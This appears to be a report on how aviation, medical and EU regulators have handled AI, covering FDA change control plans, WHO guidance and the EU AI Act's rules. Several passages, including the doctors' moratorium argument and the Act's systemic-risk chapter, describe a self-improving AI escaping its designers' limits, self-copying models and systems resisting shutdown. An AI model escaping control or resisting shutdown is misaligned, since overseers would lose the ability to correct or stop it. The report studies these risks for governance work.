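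Industry is supposed to supply the detailed method that both agencies need. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation electronics, run a joint committee on AI. In 2021 the committee published a statement of concerns about where existing standards fail. Its main document, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, was due at the end of 2026, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), slides from ELISA, a project on using the Linux operating system in safety-critical products.

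The committee decided to begin with supervised learning in which training ends before the system is used. The same restriction kept reward hacking out of AMLAS, and will probably keep it out of this standard too. The standard doesn't address the warning about advanced AI, even in a reformulated form. Its users will already have a function in mind, such as finding a runway, and will ask how to develop it properly. If regulators accept compliance with the standard, as they do with standards for conventional software, its scope will in practice determine which kinds of AI can be used in aircraft.

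The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, could spread a common approach to AI more widely, because it sets minimum standards for 193 member states. So far, members have mainly used it to compare their work on AI, and that work has not addressed general AI.

EASA has explained its method at such meetings. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) offered common terms and a list of things to ask a company about: the system's intended function, its limits, the data behind it, and who remains responsible under advanced automation. It said it did not want other countries to copy its model unchanged. The questions are all about a particular product with an intended use. An authority that adopts the list will therefore inherit EASA's restriction to narrow AI, perhaps without reading the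 guidelines in which a group of experts suggested keeping the larger danger under review.

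## From 2019: medical regulators treat AI as a device that changes

Aviation authorities avoid the problem of software that keeps learning by approving only models that stay fixed in service, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to solve it. By 2019 the FDA had approved several AI devices, typically with "locked" algorithms, which do not change with use. A program that examines photographs of moles, however, could keep improving as dermatologists send it more photographs.

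The FDA's rules did not suit software that kept changing. A maker had to apply again whenever a change significantly affected performance, so a program that adjusted itself every week would always be waiting for approval. If the FDA had dropped the requirement, hospitals could have ended up using a program quite different from the one the agency had approved.

The FDA's April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, suggested approving changes to such software in advance. A maker would define a "region of potential changes" to the original device and explain how it would keep the software safe within it. The FDA warned that it might need new legal powers to do this. Congress wrote such plans into device law in December 2022.

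### Approving changes in advance

The FDA calls the arrangement a predetermined change control plan. It issued final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), that December and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change in enough detail for someone to test it. The list also states whether people or software will make the change, and whether it will reach every copy of the device or only some hospitals.
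- **Modification protocol.** This sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the pass marks. It also covers how the maker will tell users about an update and, where relevant, how it will restore an earlier version.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will limit the risks.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After that, the maker can carry out a listed change without asking again, provided it follows the protocol and keeps records. It will probably need a new application for a significant change that is not on the list, or for a listed change that doesn't follow the protocol. A maker that departs from its plan risks having its device seized.

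The guidance includes invented examples, some of which the table summarises.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with about the same sensitivity | A claim to predict a crisis before it starts |
| Skin lesion software | Two more smartphones with good enough cameras | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
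| X-ray software that finds misplaced feeding tubes | Better detection and more types of X-ray machine | Finding collapsed lungs as well |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with one disorder | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

The ventilator example shows how literally the FDA reads a plan. The retrained software might work very well, but the maker used a different test from the one it had promised.

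In 2019 the FDA would have let the feeding-tube software start alerting nurses directly once it was accurate enough, even though this changes what the device is for. The 2022 law requires every planned change to stay within the device's intended use, and the 2024 version of the example no longer includes the alert to nurses. The FDA has also become more cautious about continuous learning, which first prompted this work. It will "consider" plans in which software updates itself, and suggests that makers limit how far the updates can go.

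Most AI devices still have no plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among the 168 AI devices the agency authorised in 2024, and 15 of the 28 were for radiology devices.

Makers of one type of device now have a legal duty to plan for changes to it. *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), a June order in the Federal Register, covers software that takes measurements from medical images and has a change plan. The first such product estimates what share of the blood in the heart each beat pumps out. Makers of this type of software must document planned changes, assess the risks of those changes and give users a version history. The FDA identified three risks: the software could give a wrong result, an approved change could make its results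 wrong, or users could misunderstand what has changed.

### A lung scan before and after an update

Fibresolve, from the Californian company IMVARIA, looks in CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Doctors find it hard to distinguish from more than 200 other lung diseases, and they sometimes have to take a surgical biopsy, which can be fatal. The FDA authorised the first version of Fibresolve along with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. Some of its authors work for IMVARIA.

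Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network and also uses the patient's age, sex, and the amount of air they can forcibly breathe out. If the breathing test result is missing, the software uses version 1.

The protocol required the update to be "non-inferior", with a margin of ten percentage points. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, calculated the difference (new minus old), and checked that the lower end of the confidence interval was above −10 percentage points.

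| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected (sensitivity) | 34 of 83, or 41.0% | 37 of 83, or 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it whom it cleared (specificity) | 188 of 217, or 86.6% | 191 of 217, or 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed easily, finding three more patients with the disease and giving three fewer false alarms, though a gain that small could be chance. In the 137 patients whose scans were of the quality the device is meant for, sensitivity rose from 55.0 to 57.5 per cent, or one extra patient out of 40, and specificity rose from 82.5 to 84.5 per cent. Both versions detected only about 12 per cent of cases in people whose lungs still worked well.

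A ten-point margin is wide for a device that detects 41 per cent of cases. With enough patients, a new version that detected only 35 per cent could also have passed. The margin would be more dangerous if a maker compared each update only with the one before. Three updates in a row could each lose four points and pass, leaving the device 12 points worse than the one the FDA approved. In its intensive care example, the FDA prevents this by having the maker compare the update with the original device.

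Reusing the same patients may also make later versions fit those patients rather than patients in general, because developers learn a little about the test set each time they see how a version performs on it. The FDA raised this problem in 2019 and asked makers to limit it. The effect is probably slight after one update.

Researchers have also found that a related version of Fibresolve can predict which patients will die. To sell the software for that purpose, IMVARIA would presumably have to apply again, like the maker of the monitor that learned to predict a crisis.

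### Change without runaway change

The Asilomar principles call for strict controls on self-improving AI, and a change plan is a strict control on software that improves. This similarity does not by itself show that the warning reached the FDA.

In 2019 the FDA cited an international scheme for grading the risk of medical software, its own existing rules on software changes, and similar plans it had already accepted for genetic sequencing tests. It did not cite AI safety research or use the field's distinctive terms. The FDA seems to have reached the idea through its own work, much as aviation engineers did with unintended functions.

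The 2024 guidance has one link to the politics of advanced AI, because it takes its definition of AI from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. But the order had copied that definition from a 2020 law, so the guidance took only wording from the order and no warning about advanced AI.

The FDA also means something different by unpredictable change. Its plans cover changes that a maker has chosen and can test, whereas people who wrote about self-improving AI feared changes that nobody had chosen. The agency's closest example is the intensive care monitor, which its maker retrained to detect crises better and then found could predict them, an ability nobody had asked for. The maker has to apply to the FDA because it noticed the ability and wants to advertise it. If nobody had noticed, the maker would not have applied, which hardly matters for a heart monitor but could matter for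 a language model or in aviation.

### General-purpose models reach the FDA

In November 2024 the FDA asked its new Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to discuss generative AI. A briefing document quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *FDA advisory committee to roll up sleeves on generative AI this week* said the technology has risks that "challenge FDA's approach to the regulation of devices".

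One of those challenges undermines the change plan. A company that builds a medical device on a language model often rents the model from another company, which may disclose little about how it was trained and can alter it at any time. The device maker therefore cannot list those alterations in advance.

The FDA asked the committee what evidence it should demand before approval, what new controls the risks required, and how to monitor devices in use. It also asked about devices that send queries to consumer AI services that are not medical devices. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the members wanted makers to report how often a device invents things and whether it gives the same answer twice. They recommended testing at each hospital as well as in the laboratory, and considered it essential to keep a trained person involved. They worried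 that people would trust a device too much because it sounds human. They had less advice about rented models, saying that makers should provide what information they can and that the FDA would need new tools to judge the rest.

The committee also advised that risk management should focus on "the risk of patient harm". This is ordinary advice from a medical panel, but it leaves out harm to people who are not patients.

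A year later the committee discussed chatbots that provide therapy. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on "broadly available generative AI tools", according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). So the committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression who has refused therapy, rather than the chatbots that people were already using for emotional support.

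The FDA then asked the members to imagine removing the safeguards one by one. In the first case, people with a diagnosis could buy the chatbot without a prescription. Next, the chatbot made the diagnosis itself, and then it treated several conditions. Finally, the FDA asked about children. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) says the panel saw benefits, especially for patients in rural areas, but was uneasy about anything beyond mild symptoms. The risks members listed were invented answers, missed signs of distress, worsening symptoms, self-harm and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. They wanted independent trials, a single button for reaching human help, and perhaps evidence that the chatbot does as well alone as with a person involved.

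They also wanted a common scale for how much a device does by itself, and discussed the levels of automation used for self-driving cars, which an outside speaker had presented. That presentation is a documented case of an idea passing from one regulated industry to another. There is no comparable documented link between the committee and the warnings about advanced AI.

The FDA has not yet made binding rules for generative AI. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a page from the maker of a wellbeing app, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list in September 2026 and found no generative AI product for mental health. On 18 August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate generative AI devices and asked for comments. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the FDA proposes to grade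 devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. EASA grades aircraft systems in much the same way.

*GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments. The Chamber, which represents businesses, supported the two scales but wanted the FDA to refine them. Groups representing doctors and hospitals asked the agency to hold developers responsible for a device's safety because developers are best placed to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The same dispute over who is responsible for a faulty product has surrounded driver-assistance systems for years.

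### The WHO considers society as a whole

The World Health Organization (WHO) advises governments and does not approve products, so it can consider effects that no single device causes. In January 2024 it published guidance on large multimodal models, which can accept several kinds of input, such as text and images, and produce several kinds of output. The guidance, part of a series called *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, contains more than 40 recommendations. It covers false answers, bias and excessive trust in machines, which the FDA's committee also covered later that year, as well as effects on society.

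The WHO was concerned that these models would strengthen the few companies that can afford to build them, and that training and running them uses a lot of energy and water. It also raised the less familiar possibility that humans could lose their authority over what counts as true, including in science and medicine, if people come to treat a model's plausible answers as knowledge.

That is the closest the WHO's account of these risks comes to advanced AI risk, but it describes people gradually ceasing to rely on their own judgement rather than a machine escaping their control. The WHO also recommends familiar remedies. It says governments should assign an agency to assess and approve models for use in health care, and independent auditors should examine widely used models after release.

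### Doctors call for a moratorium

In May 2023, three weeks before the one-sentence statement on extinction, Frederik Federspiel of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and four colleagues published "Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence" in *BMJ Global Health*. It was the clearest attempt to bring the warning into medicine. Some of the five belonged to International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize for explaining what nuclear war would do to people's health. They hoped doctors would do something similar for AI.

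The argument begins with narrow AI and treats politics, security and work as influences on health. AI can help governments and companies watch and manipulate people. It can enable weapons that select and kill targets without human supervision. It can also put large numbers of people out of work, and unemployment is bad for health. Doctors have long made similar arguments about poverty and war, so these parts needed few new assumptions.

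Federspiel and colleagues argued that a general AI able to improve its own code could escape the limits its designers set. If it were connected to the internet, vehicles, robots or weapons, it might attack people, take control of them, or use up resources they depend on, whether or not anyone intended this. They cited a survey in which 18 per cent of participants expected such an AI to be catastrophic for human existence. They called for a moratorium on developing self-improving general AI until effective regulation exists.

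The doctors' moratorium had a narrower target than the pause the Future of Life Institute had requested in March, and it had no end date. It was also harder to apply, because laboratories could argue for years about whether a system is general and improves itself. The institute's threshold, whether a model is more powerful than GPT-4, was a simpler test.

The best-known statement of the opposing view is an editorial in *Nature* that June, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It addressed the wider debate rather than the article by Federspiel and colleagues. *Nature*'s editors argued that talk of extinction suits technology companies because it makes their products seem immensely powerful and draws attention from harms that regulators could act on now, such as biased decisions and surveillance. The objection only partly applies to Federspiel and colleagues,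 who spent most of their article on those harms. It applies better to the final step of their argument, which relies on a survey of opinion instead of the kind of cases that support the earlier steps.

No medical regulator seems to have cited the article. The FDA's 2024 guidance names three journal articles as examples of the response to its 2019 proposal, and all three are about regulating or maintaining medical software. The official summaries of the two committee meetings do not mention the article or a moratorium. Federspiel and colleagues asked doctors to campaign and governments to legislate, but they asked nothing of the regulators who approve medical devices, so it would be unfair to say that the FDA ignored the article.

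### Europe and Britain

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines, not devices, so it mostly encounters AI as a tool that drug companies use. In a paper the agency completed in September 2024, how much a model may change depends on its task. A model that sorts reports of side effects may keep learning. In a decisive clinical trial, the company must freeze the model before anyone looks at the results, because otherwise the company could adjust it until the drug appeared to work.

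The European Commission has proposed amending the EU's separate law on medical devices to add change plans like the FDA's. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that these plans would cover only changes a maker can foresee when it applies, and that makers of innovative AI often cannot foresee them. Many now avoid the expense of a new assessment by selling a model that never changes.

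In 2023 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada agreed joint principles for change plans. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* summarises one of them as requiring that planned changes be clearly defined and verifiable. The MHRA called its own work on adaptive AI "Project Ship of Theseus", after the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship once all its planks have been replaced. Since 2024 it has also run the AI Airlock, in which companies try out new AI devices under supervision so that the agency can find out where its rules do not fit. This is a sensible way to learn about existing products, but it depends on companies bringing them to the agency.

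### Prescriptions in Utah

American states license doctors and decide who may prescribe drugs, while the FDA regulates medical products. A state can therefore give AI medical authority without device approval. In 2024 Utah created an office that can relax state rules for companies testing AI. In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs.

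On 5 October Utah went further and approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can write new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI chooses from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a doctor reviews only a weekly sample.

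The formula for test miles and missed aircraft shows what those stages can establish. If doctors find no serious mistake in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as

−ln(0.05) ÷ 100 ≈ 3 per cent.

After 500 cases without a mistake, the figure falls to about 0.6 per cent. That is probably good enough for acne cream, where a bad choice usually means a rash, but it would be alarming for a blood thinner. The arithmetic does not account for this difference, so a state could use the same thresholds for both.

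Two years earlier, the FDA's advisers had called a trained person in the loop essential. Utah's pilot removes that person in stages, based on the number of patients. The state has chosen the drugs carefully, and the pilot could provide better evidence than any committee. But a state decides who may prescribe, while a product regulator decides whether a product is safe, and neither has to consider how much authority AI should have across medicine.

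### Intended use or more urgent harms

The legal definition of a medical device is one possible explanation for medical regulators' silence on advanced AI. In American law, software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing or treating disease. The same language model can therefore be a device in a therapy app but not in a general chatbot. The FDA can refuse to let a company sell the app, but it cannot stop a laboratory from training the model. People who propose an "FDA for AI" want some agency to have the power to stop that training. Bhatt's opening remark in 2025 and the requirement to keep every planned change within the intended use both fit this explanation well.

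The law does not explain everything, because an agency's powers can grow. In 2019 the FDA noticed a problem that its rules did not fit and warned that it might need new powers, and Congress acted within four years. In 2024 the FDA told its advisers that it was again considering options that might require new authority. It could have included the dangers of general models in that discussion, if only to recommend that someone else deal with them. The law also does not explain the WHO's choice of topics. The WHO was free to discuss any risk to society, and it chose market power, energy, water and knowledge.

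The other explanation is that nearer harms came first. By the time the committee met in 2025, families had sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers, so officials with limited time had an obvious place to start. *Nature*'s editors assumed that the two sets of concerns compete for attention, but among the general public they may not. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms (2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). A regulator's staff can't add concerns as easily, since each one takes up meetings and drafts. Still, no medical regulator has publicly said that it considered the larger danger and put it aside for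 this reason.

Intended use explains the FDA's choices better than urgency does, because it appears in the agency's own documents and accounts for both what the agency included and what it left out. Urgency probably explains more about the WHO. Under either explanation, anyone who wants to raise the subject of advanced AI must first show that it is a medical one. Federspiel and colleagues tried to do that by counting democracy, peace and work among the causes of health. That position is respectable in public health, but it is of little use to someone reviewing an application for lung-scan software.

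## From 2021: the EU AI Act divides general AI risk from product safety

The European Commission based its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act on a product's intended purpose, the same idea that limits the FDA. The Act is a horizontal law, so it applies across industries. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens, and to put strict requirements on "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or diagnosing disease. Most other systems would be subject to few or no requirements.

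The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' products. A language model has no single intended purpose, so a law organised by purpose had no obvious place for it. By 2024 the legislators had added a separate chapter for such models, and that chapter covered the dangers campaigners had warned about. Cars, aircraft, medical devices and telecoms networks stayed in the part of the Act that deals with uses.

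### How general-purpose models entered the Act

In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute told the Commission that a law based on single uses would miss systems with many uses. That November Slovenia, then chairing the negotiations between national governments, added general-purpose AI to a draft, but only to state that releasing such a system did not by itself trigger the Act's requirements. France replaced this exemption with duties in 2022. In December of that year the governments agreed that general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses should meet some of the high-risk requirements, in a form the Commission would settle later.

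The drafts therefore covered the subject before ChatGPT appeared, but the warnings of 2023 pushed it further. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act, including its lead negotiators Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, published a reply to the letter that had asked for a six-month pause. They thought parts of the letter alarmist but agreed with its main message, that very powerful AI needed political attention, and promised to use the Act to provide rules. Their reply is unusually direct evidence that a warning had reached the people writing a law. In June the Parliament voted for duties on the makers of "foundation models", including risk assessment and testing with independent experts.

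In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. In June 2023 more than 150 executives signed a letter objecting that the Parliament's version of the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Some of them were from Airbus, Renault and Siemens, which had decades of experience with product regulation and might one day buy the models being regulated.

In November 2023, when the negotiations were almost finished, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on models with codes of conduct. The developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had lobbied against binding duties. The three governments argued that the law should regulate uses, because that is where harm occurs, and that heavy duties on models would hold back European developers. The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, a non-profit working on the governance of advanced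 AI, lobbied for binding duties. They argued that if the law did not cover models, small companies that build products would be responsible for flaws that only the model's maker could find or repair.

The compromise of December 2023 has two tiers of obligations. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

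Systemic risk means a danger that comes from the most capable models and can spread through the many products built on them. The preamble's examples include help with biological weapons, models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That last phrase is also in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at an AI safety summit a month before the deal. The wording about self-copying matches a code that the G7 countries published in the same week as the summit. These phrases are unusual enough to show that the warning reached the Act through statements by governments. The EU took up the warning on this point by naming loss of control in the Act and attaching duties to it.

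A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply. Its signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both 2023 warnings, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Officials needed a way to decide which models carry systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. For a typical language model, a common estimate is

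operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would need

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is below the threshold. Twice as much text would take it to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above. With 10,000 chips that each manage 400 trillion useful operations a second, a developer would reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days.

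The threshold requires neither a failure rate nor past accidents, so it avoids the difficulty that certification engineers would have with the warnings. A developer also knows its computing budget before training starts, but discovers many of a model's abilities only afterwards. However, the threshold doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, and a small model trained on a larger one's answers can acquire many of its abilities with little computing power.

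The legislators anticipated some of this. The Commission can change the threshold or classify a model below it as a systemic risk, and a provider can argue that its model above the threshold is not one, so the threshold is best understood as a rule about which providers to examine first.

### Where the Act puts each sector

The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law for that product requires an independent assessment. Annex I lists these product laws in two sections, and the Act applies very differently to the products in each.

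The Act applies directly to products covered by Section A. Their makers must meet its requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and an assessor checks these together with the rest of the product. Almost none of this applies to products covered by Section B. Instead, Articles 102 to 109 amend each sector's own law so that the Commission must take the requirements "into account" when it writes new technical rules for that sector.

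| Sector | Place in the Act | How the requirements reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Annex I, Section A | Directly | 2 August 2028 (originally 2027) |
| Radio equipment, such as phones and routers | Annex I, Section A | Directly | 2 August 2028 (originally 2027) |
| Cars | Annex I, Section B | Through future vehicle rules | None fixed |
| Aircraft | Annex I, Section B | Through future aviation rules | None fixed |
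| Critical digital infrastructure, including telecoms networks | Annex III | Directly | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |

The sections follow an older division in EU law. For devices and radios, the law sets broad safety goals, and standards supply the detail. Cars and aircraft need approval from a public authority under long technical rules, many of them agreed with other countries. If the AI Act had applied directly, a carmaker could have faced separate rules from Geneva and Brussels.

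The key term for telecoms is "safety component". Amendments passed in 2026 exclude AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience, but include any system whose failure would endanger health or safety. Software that spreads traffic across mobile masts optimises performance, but if its failure could also cut off emergency calls, an operator and a regulator could easily disagree about which rule applies.

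The amendments also narrowed the rules for radio equipment. Some radio products need an independent assessment only because they might interfere with other signals, and that assessment no longer makes the AI inside them high-risk.

### Human oversight in a hospital and a cockpit

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Human oversight was also one of the seven requirements that EASA adopted from the EU's expert group. Article 14 lists five things that the person overseeing the system must be able to do. The table applies them to lung-scan software like Fibresolve, if it were on sale in the EU, and to an aircraft camera that detects traffic and can start a turn to avoid it.

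| The person must be able to | Lung-scan software | Aircraft camera |
|---|---|---|
| Understand its limits and notice faults | The doctor knows that it misses most early cases | The display warns the pilot when haze makes the camera unreliable |
| Avoid relying on it too much | The doctor reads the scan before seeing the result | The pilot keeps looking out of the window |
| Interpret its output | The result shows how strong the evidence is | The display shows where the other aircraft is |
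| Override it | The doctor ignores the result | The pilot takes the controls |
| Stop it safely | The doctor closes the program | The system leaves the aircraft in stable flight |

The last row shows that the legislators had considered the problem Emil Vlad raised with the IEEE. Article 14 requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. This is trivial for the scan software, but it may be the hardest of the five requirements for the aircraft, because interrupting a turn can be more dangerous than completing it.

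The requirements differ more in legal force than in engineering. From August 2028, the maker of the scan software will have to prove all five points to a notified body, a government-authorised organisation that assesses products, before selling the software.

Article 14 does not directly bind the camera's maker, which will instead have to meet whatever aviation rules the Commission adopts. EASA is doing the preparatory work for those rules. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations, EASA's proposal of November 2025 is meant to match the Act's high-risk requirements and includes guidance on human factors. For a camera that advises a pilot, the aviation rules will probably require much the same as Article 14.

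EASA's latest concept paper would let an independent monitoring system replace the human supervisor of an aircraft that flies unsupervised. A device maker could hardly present such a system as human oversight, but EASA has more freedom because its rules can take a requirement into account and still depart from it.

Like the expert group's question about a stop button, Article 14 does not require anyone to test whether the system would resist being stopped. That concern falls under the Act's chapter on models.

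### The digital omnibus

The high-risk requirements were due to start in August 2026, but preparations fell behind. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) attributes the delay to missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities and assessors. It estimates that the changes would save between €297 million and €433 million.

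The Commission wanted the starting date to depend on when the standards were ready, but the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed dates. According to *AI Act Documents*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the legislation, the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline it postponed. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The EU therefore now enforces its rules on general AI risk, but most of its rules on AI in products do not apply yet.

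The delay gives device makers another reason to sell software that never changes. If the first unit of a device reaches the market before the new date, the maker can generally go on selling that model without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

The omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B and required the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation object to this change. They describe a forklift truck whose AI braking fails to recognise a worker, leaving no record that could establish the cause. They warn that although manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, standards cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

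Their worry applies more strongly to cars and aircraft, where the Commission has no deadline. The omnibus says only that sector laws will include the requirements "in due course". It did fill some gaps in the original list of provisions under which the Commission must consider the requirements, by adding seven articles of EU aviation law. It also lets member states allow real-world tests of AI-enabled vehicles and other Section B products.

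Contrary to the unions, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly buy the EU time. That is a fair assessment for the device makers, because their requirements survived almost intact.

### The dispute over medical devices

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move medical devices to Section B as well. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, the industry group MedTech Europe argues that a separate procedure for the AI in these devices would repeat existing checks without making patients safer. A company that makes software for detecting cancer in tissue samples, for example, must already prove to device assessors that the software works and monitor it after sale.

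Health campaigners disagreed. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objects that devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that go with it. It argues that copying the requirements into device law later would not close the gap.

The national governments wanted both sets of rules to apply, and MedTech Europe acknowledged that the governments' position prevailed. Devices therefore remain in Section A. As a concession, the omnibus lets the Commission switch off particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equal protection, and the Commission must specify these cases by August 2027. Risk management is an obvious candidate, because device law covers it thoroughly. Human oversight is a weaker candidate, because device law deals with user errors but has no close equivalent of the AI Act's Article 14.

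The question is still open because the Commission is also revising device law. Its December 2025 proposal, which would introduce change plans like the FDA's, would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains that the Commission would then have to update the safety requirements in device law, taking the AI Act into account. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), and would then have to agree a final text with EU governments.

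An expert quoted by the trade site Medical Device Network welcomed the idea of a move but expected a "disorderly transition". A company preparing for August 2028 may be building a compliance system for rules that will no longer apply to it directly by then.

In this dispute, the industry wanted fewer procedures and the campaigners wanted better protection for patients. Neither side was arguing about advanced AI or the risk that a general system might escape human control.

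### How a committee turns duties into standards

Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but does not define a test for it. That task belongs to JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, with a secretariat at Danish Standards. The work goes through several stages:

1. The Commission asks for standards on particular subjects, such as human oversight or record-keeping.
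2. National standards bodies send experts, who draft the text in working groups.
3. The national bodies comment on the draft and vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the result and can list it in the EU's Official Journal.

If a company follows a listed standard, authorities presume that it has met the matching legal duty unless someone shows otherwise. This is called a "presumption of conformity". Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* describes the aim as making legal requirements easier to translate into processes a company can follow. In practice, the committee decides much of what those requirements mean.

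The committee missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 it had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

Some people concerned with advanced AI have joined the work. SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies how to manage risks from the most capable models, has contributed experts. The AI Standards Lab has too, and its co-founder Koen Holtman has published mathematical research on designing AI systems that do not resist shutdown. Companies have a much larger presence. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half of the members it could identify worked for companies or consultancies.

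The subject of the work limits these experts more than the people they work with do. The Commission's request for standards covers high-risk systems, so an expert who worries about machines resisting shutdown has to raise it as a matter of product safety. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models and relies on the code of practice for them instead. A provider that follows the code has evidence of good faith but no presumption of conformity.

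### A general-purpose model inside a regulated product

The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, and product authorities supervise devices, cars and aircraft. This division becomes difficult to apply when a company builds a general-purpose model into a product, such as a hospital device that relies on a rented language model.

There are good reasons to divide the work. Few people know how to test whether a model will help with weapons or try to evade its operators. If four sector regulators in each of the EU's 27 countries did this testing, they would test the same model 108 times, mostly with staff who had never done it before. A flaw in a model can also affect thousands of products, and its maker can often correct it once for all of them. Product regulators know things the AI Office does not, such as how tired doctors are at the end of a night shift.

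However, the danger may come from combining the model with the device. A model that passed its tests in a laboratory might behave differently once a manufacturer has retrained it and connected it to patient records, medicine pumps and the internet. The AI Office sees the model without those connections, while the device assessor sees them but tests the product mainly for its medical purpose, so each could reasonably believe that the other had covered the risk.

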